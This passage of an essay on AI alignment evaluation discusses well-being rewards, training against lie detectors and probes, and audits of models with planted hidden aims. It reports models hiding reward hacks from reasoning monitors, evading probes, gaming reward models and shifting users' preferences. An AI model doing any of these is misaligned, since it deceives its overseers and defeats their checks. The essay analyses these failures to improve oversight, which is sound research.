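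The danger is greatest when someone profits from changing what users want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually shifts users' preferences toward its own ends while appearing to serve their wishes. A developer can reduce the risk by rewarding results that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the user paid off a debt or knows how to cancel a subscription. But someone other than the user then has to decide which results matter.

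### Well-being as a target

Despite these difficulties, Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. The researchers think immediate preference is a fine target for tasks like coding and summarizing but fails when people ask for help with their lives. They cite a trial in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but ended up no better off.

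One of their examples is a user who keeps asking about someone's mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, so rating single replies would not penalize it, but repeating it for many weeks can keep the user from facing the truth.

Besides the model that predicts outcomes, they propose two other sources of reward. The option that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, or giving comfort without endorsing the user's account. This again judges single responses, so it is only as good as the evidence that those qualities help. The option that needs the most resources is to compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity followed.

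To measure the outcomes themselves, they suggest asking willing users days or weeks later. Researchers would use the answers only to evaluate models at first, and in training once they have validated the measures. Studies of groups could use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside questions about the particular decision. The questions about the decision are likely to be far more useful as a reward. If one conversation shifted general life satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations, a study would need about 157,000 conversations per arm to detect it.

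Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are noisy and threaten privacy, and they want companies to collect as little data as possible, only from people who agree. They reply that companies already train on engagement and retention, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits this effect. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't reduce the noise in follow-ups.

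They would guard against paternalism by letting users choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

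Users could choose a coach, but the company would still decide whether to reward life satisfaction, progress toward a goal or lack of regret. It also earns more when people keep talking to the model, even if they would be better off talking to it less. Anderson and colleagues would require the company to disclose what each mode optimizes, so that users and auditors could check. They also want limits on harm to others, since advice that leaves a user content may be bad for the user's partner.

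A user could supply the measure by stating a goal, as Alice did when she asked for help with her diet. The company would have to decide what to do when she changes her mind. Under Anderson and colleagues' proposal, the coach could remind her of her goal, but she could overrule the coach and order the fast food.

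## Keeping a check that training has not touched

Audits, probes and follow-up surveys measure something close to a developer's goal, not the goal itself. A model trained on one of these measurements can raise its score either by getting closer to the goal or by exploiting the difference between the goal and the measurement, and the score can't show which happened. This problem is smallest when the measurement is closest to the goal. A sound proof checker remains a good test however long a model trains on it, because any proof that passes is valid. A lie detector is much less safe to reuse, since a model can pass it by lying in ways the detector misses.

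*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model that behaves as intended (an aligned model), but only 10% of them work. 90% of aligned models pass a certain test, as do 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 100 models and only then runs the test, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes models for failing the test during training, and the test is easy to fool, the misaligned models learn to pass too, and the chance falls back to about 10%.

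Holding the test back requires training more models. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. It also helps only if some of the ideas work, since trying another one achieves nothing if they all fail for the same reason.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training on the test can still be the better choice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

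$$\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

With the test held back, the odds that a model that passes is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even. Suppose that training on the test makes it useless, so that every model passes, but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The odds then rise to 1.5. So whether to hold a test back depends on how much training on it improves the models as well as how much it damages the test. Training can also make a test worse than useless. If models score higher for confessing fewer mistakes, one that never confesses will outscore one that is mostly honest.

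### An accident with written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example of this damage. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the report analyzes a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model.

During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

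The model probably stopped mentioning its shortcuts because an attempt that admitted a shortcut got a lower reward than one that took the same shortcut silently. It could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and the second was likely easier to learn. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it comes from comparing two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as a reason Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

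Other companies have made the same mistake with less visible effects. OpenAI accidentally let some of its graders read the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of models in training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear decline in how well the reasoning reveals misbehavior. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure from such grading would cause a decline, and it aims to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

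Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concluded in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the pressure was probably weak. But the reviewer describes a loss that OpenAI's measurements could have missed. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those, the model could learn to leave the wish out while its reasoning stayed just as informative about everything else. OpenAI would then lose the evidence it most needed, while its overall score would hardly change.

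### Should developers train on internal signals?

Google and OpenAI both try to keep graders away from written reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether a model's internal activity needs the same protection.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs and never on the method they use to inspect it. If they train on the inspection method, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer see what the model is doing where they most need to know. On this view, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) is valuable as a final test, and a company that uses it in training makes that test unreliable.

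Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks people should research the use of interpretability in training. He argues that all training rewards an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and nobody objects to using measures of behavior. Experiments can test whether measures of a model's internals become unreliable sooner. Developers might also use internal measures to specify goals that they can't specify through outputs, such as behaving well for reasons other than knowing that a test is under way. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is ready to serve as a final check on a trained model, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough.

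Nanda considers some methods riskier than others. If developers keep retraining a probe during the run, the model may end up with nothing a probe can read. If they leave the probe fixed, they can probably train a new one afterward.

The best reply to Nanda is that companies might adopt a technique from this research because it improves their products, before anyone knows which safety tools it breaks. Nanda thought this unlikely in the near future because changing the training systems of leading models would be so difficult. But a commenter estimated that adding a probe's output to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this simple version would be only fairly annoying to build. This weakens the case that adoption is far off.

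Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, accepts the case against training language models this way but defends the method for a different kind of system. People can feel distress just from believing that a faraway friend is suffering, so Byrnes infers that the human brain's reward system responds to the brain's own beliefs. This doesn't teach people to hide their beliefs from the reward system, because rewards change what a person wants, while beliefs change when predictions fail. But in a language model, the reward can change any of the weights, including those that a probe depends on.

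Byrnes has pointed out that if the system happens to try a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector, the reward will make it repeat that plan. The separation prevents the reward from directly creating such plans, but not from selecting them. It's also unclear whether anyone could build a language model with separate parts for beliefs and desires.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* defends the company's use of probes in training. It accepts that the naive approach, adjusting a model's weights directly to lower a probe's reading, teaches the model to evade the probe. Goodfire's hallucination experiment avoided this by scoring finished attempts with a probe on a frozen copy of the model, and the probe still worked after billions of tokens of training.

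Scoring finished attempts may be safer, provided that honest attempts are common. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and cheats in half of them, and a probe catches 95% of the cheating. Training then rewards 16 honest attempts and, on average, 0.8 dishonest ones, so it mostly reinforces honesty. If only one of the 32 attempts is honest, about 1.6 dishonest ones escape the probe on average, and training mostly reinforces undetected cheating.

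Goodfire suggests keeping an independent check by training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly, but a developer can examine the finished model slowly and thoroughly. Goodfire itself raises the main objection, which is that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the others too. Goodfire is more hopeful about flexible methods, such as a second model that answers questions about the first one's activations.

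### Fresh checks for audits, probes and outcomes

If a developer uses pairs of reference letters to train a model to reduce group differences, testing it on new letters with new names will show whether it has merely memorized the training prompts. To find out whether the model has learned to treat people equally or only to write equal letters, the developer needs a different kind of test. In Demir and colleagues' experiments, for example, a method that worked well on yes-or-no questions did much less for open-ended answers.

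An audit also loses some value even if a developer uses it only to choose between models, not to train them. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true gap of 2 percentage points, and the audit's standard error is 0.5 points. By luck alone, the lowest measured gap among the ten will average about 1.2 points. Selection does far less damage than training, and here auditing the chosen version again on a fresh sample is enough to correct the error.

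A developer can train a new probe after the run, as long as the labels are also new. If the same judge labels the data for the old and new probes, its mistakes will affect both. Cundy and Gleave recommended keeping a separate monitor out of training for similar reasons in their lie-detector study.

When a developer trains a model on users' answers to a follow-up survey, setting aside some of the answers is a weak check on outcomes. If the model has learned to convince people that they made a good decision, it will also convince the users whose answers were set aside. A better check would measure something else, such as whether people who kept their gym membership know what it costs.

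### Holding out whole requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) turns this idea into a theory called Aligned-PAC learning. PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", is a standard framework for studying whether a model that does well on the examples it has seen will do well on new ones. Aligned-PAC also covers whether a model that meets the requirements it was trained on will meet new requirements.

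A requirement has three parts: a way of scoring the model's loss on an example from 0 to 1, a source of examples, and the highest average loss the developer will accept, $\tau$. For instance, a developer might require that at most 5% of a model's answers to legal questions contain an invented source. Because the limit applies to an average, an example can also be a matched pair of letters, one for Mark and one for Maria, and the requirement can limit how much more often Mark's letters mention brilliance than Maria's.

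Let $r$ be the model's true average loss on a requirement. The theory measures how badly a model fails across a collection of requirements by

$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r - \tau,\, 0)^2\big]$$

If the limit is 5% and the model invents sources in 25% of its answers, that requirement contributes (0.25 − 0.05)² = 0.04. A requirement that the model meets contributes zero, so doing very well on one requirement can't compensate for failing another. A large gap between $R$ on the whole population of requirements and $R$ on the ones used in training means that the training results overstated how well the model meets the requirements overall.

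To estimate the gap, the developer draws $N$ new requirements and tests the model on $k$ new examples of each, then does the same with $N$ draws from the training requirements. The estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$N = \frac{8}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\delta}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

with both rounded up to whole numbers. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, $N$ is 8 × 4.382/0.01, which rounds up to 3,506, and $k$ is 10. The developer therefore needs 3,506 new requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

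Even this much testing guarantees little, because the error is in squared units. Suppose a model meets every training requirement but misses every new one by 30 percentage points. The gap is then 0.3² = 0.09, and an estimate of zero would be within the permitted error. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. The bound covers the worst case, so the estimate will often be more accurate than the bound guarantees. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method for which the number of examples needed grows more slowly as the error shrinks. With the constants in their proof, though, it needs fewer examples only for errors below about 0.002.

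They offer a smaller test for a developer who wants only a pass or a fail. The model has to pass every one of a set of new requirements. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 in total), a model that misses more than 10% of all requirements by more than 10 percentage points has at most a 5% chance of passing. This seems much more practical, but a model that only just meets its requirements will probably fail one of the 60 by bad luck.

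### What the guarantee assumes

Both results assume that the developer has finished the model before drawing the new requirements. If the developer adjusts the model after seeing the test results, the next test needs new requirements.

The results also assume that the requirements are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which someone has to choose. The guarantee covers only what that distribution contains. If it consists of thousands of slight variations on hiring questions, a model can pass without anyone having tested its medical advice or whether it manipulates people. Requirements can also be scored badly. If the person judging honesty can't recognize a lie, adding more requirements of the same kind won't help.

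Few developers could write 3,506 different requirements by hand. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate them, but they warn that the agent might share blind spots with the model under test. The theory includes a way to check whether a model generalizes to new requirements but no method for training it to do so, and they leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it can be expected to meet new ones.

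### Testing the auditors

A check that training hasn't touched can still miss many faults. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and an audit with no false alarms finds nothing. The chance of a fault falls to about 9% if the audit catches 60% of such faults, and to about 0.2% if it catches 99%.

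Researchers can measure how much an audit catches by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In an experiment of this kind that Anthropic reported in March 2025, researchers taught a model about a list of supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit listed errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of scoring highly with reward models.

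Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training, and three found the hidden aim. Those three used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team, which failed, could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. This suggests that access matters a lot, but one failure is weak evidence.

Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent found the same model's hidden aim in 13% of its investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, has 56 models with planted faults, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country. The models don't admit to these faults when asked. Companies have also started to use such trials as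 safety evidence. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, for example, lists trials on deliberately faulty models alongside an audit.

A developer needs many planted faults to show that an audit is reliable. Even if the audit finds every one, it takes at least 29 for the developer to be 95% confident that the audit catches more than 90% of faults like these. The planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because auditors in such a game expect to find something and researchers can only plant faults they have thought of. A fault that arises during ordinary training might look quite different inside the model from a planted one. The lie detectors had this problem, since they worked on instructed lies but failed on trained ones.

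Models with planted faults could also help settle the dispute about internal signals. Researchers have suggested training such a model against one of several methods that detect its fault, then measuring how much of the bad behavior remains and how well the other methods still detect it. If the other methods worked as well as before, Goodfire's plan to train with some tools and test with others would look much safer. If all the methods got worse together, developers would have good reason to keep interpretability out of training.
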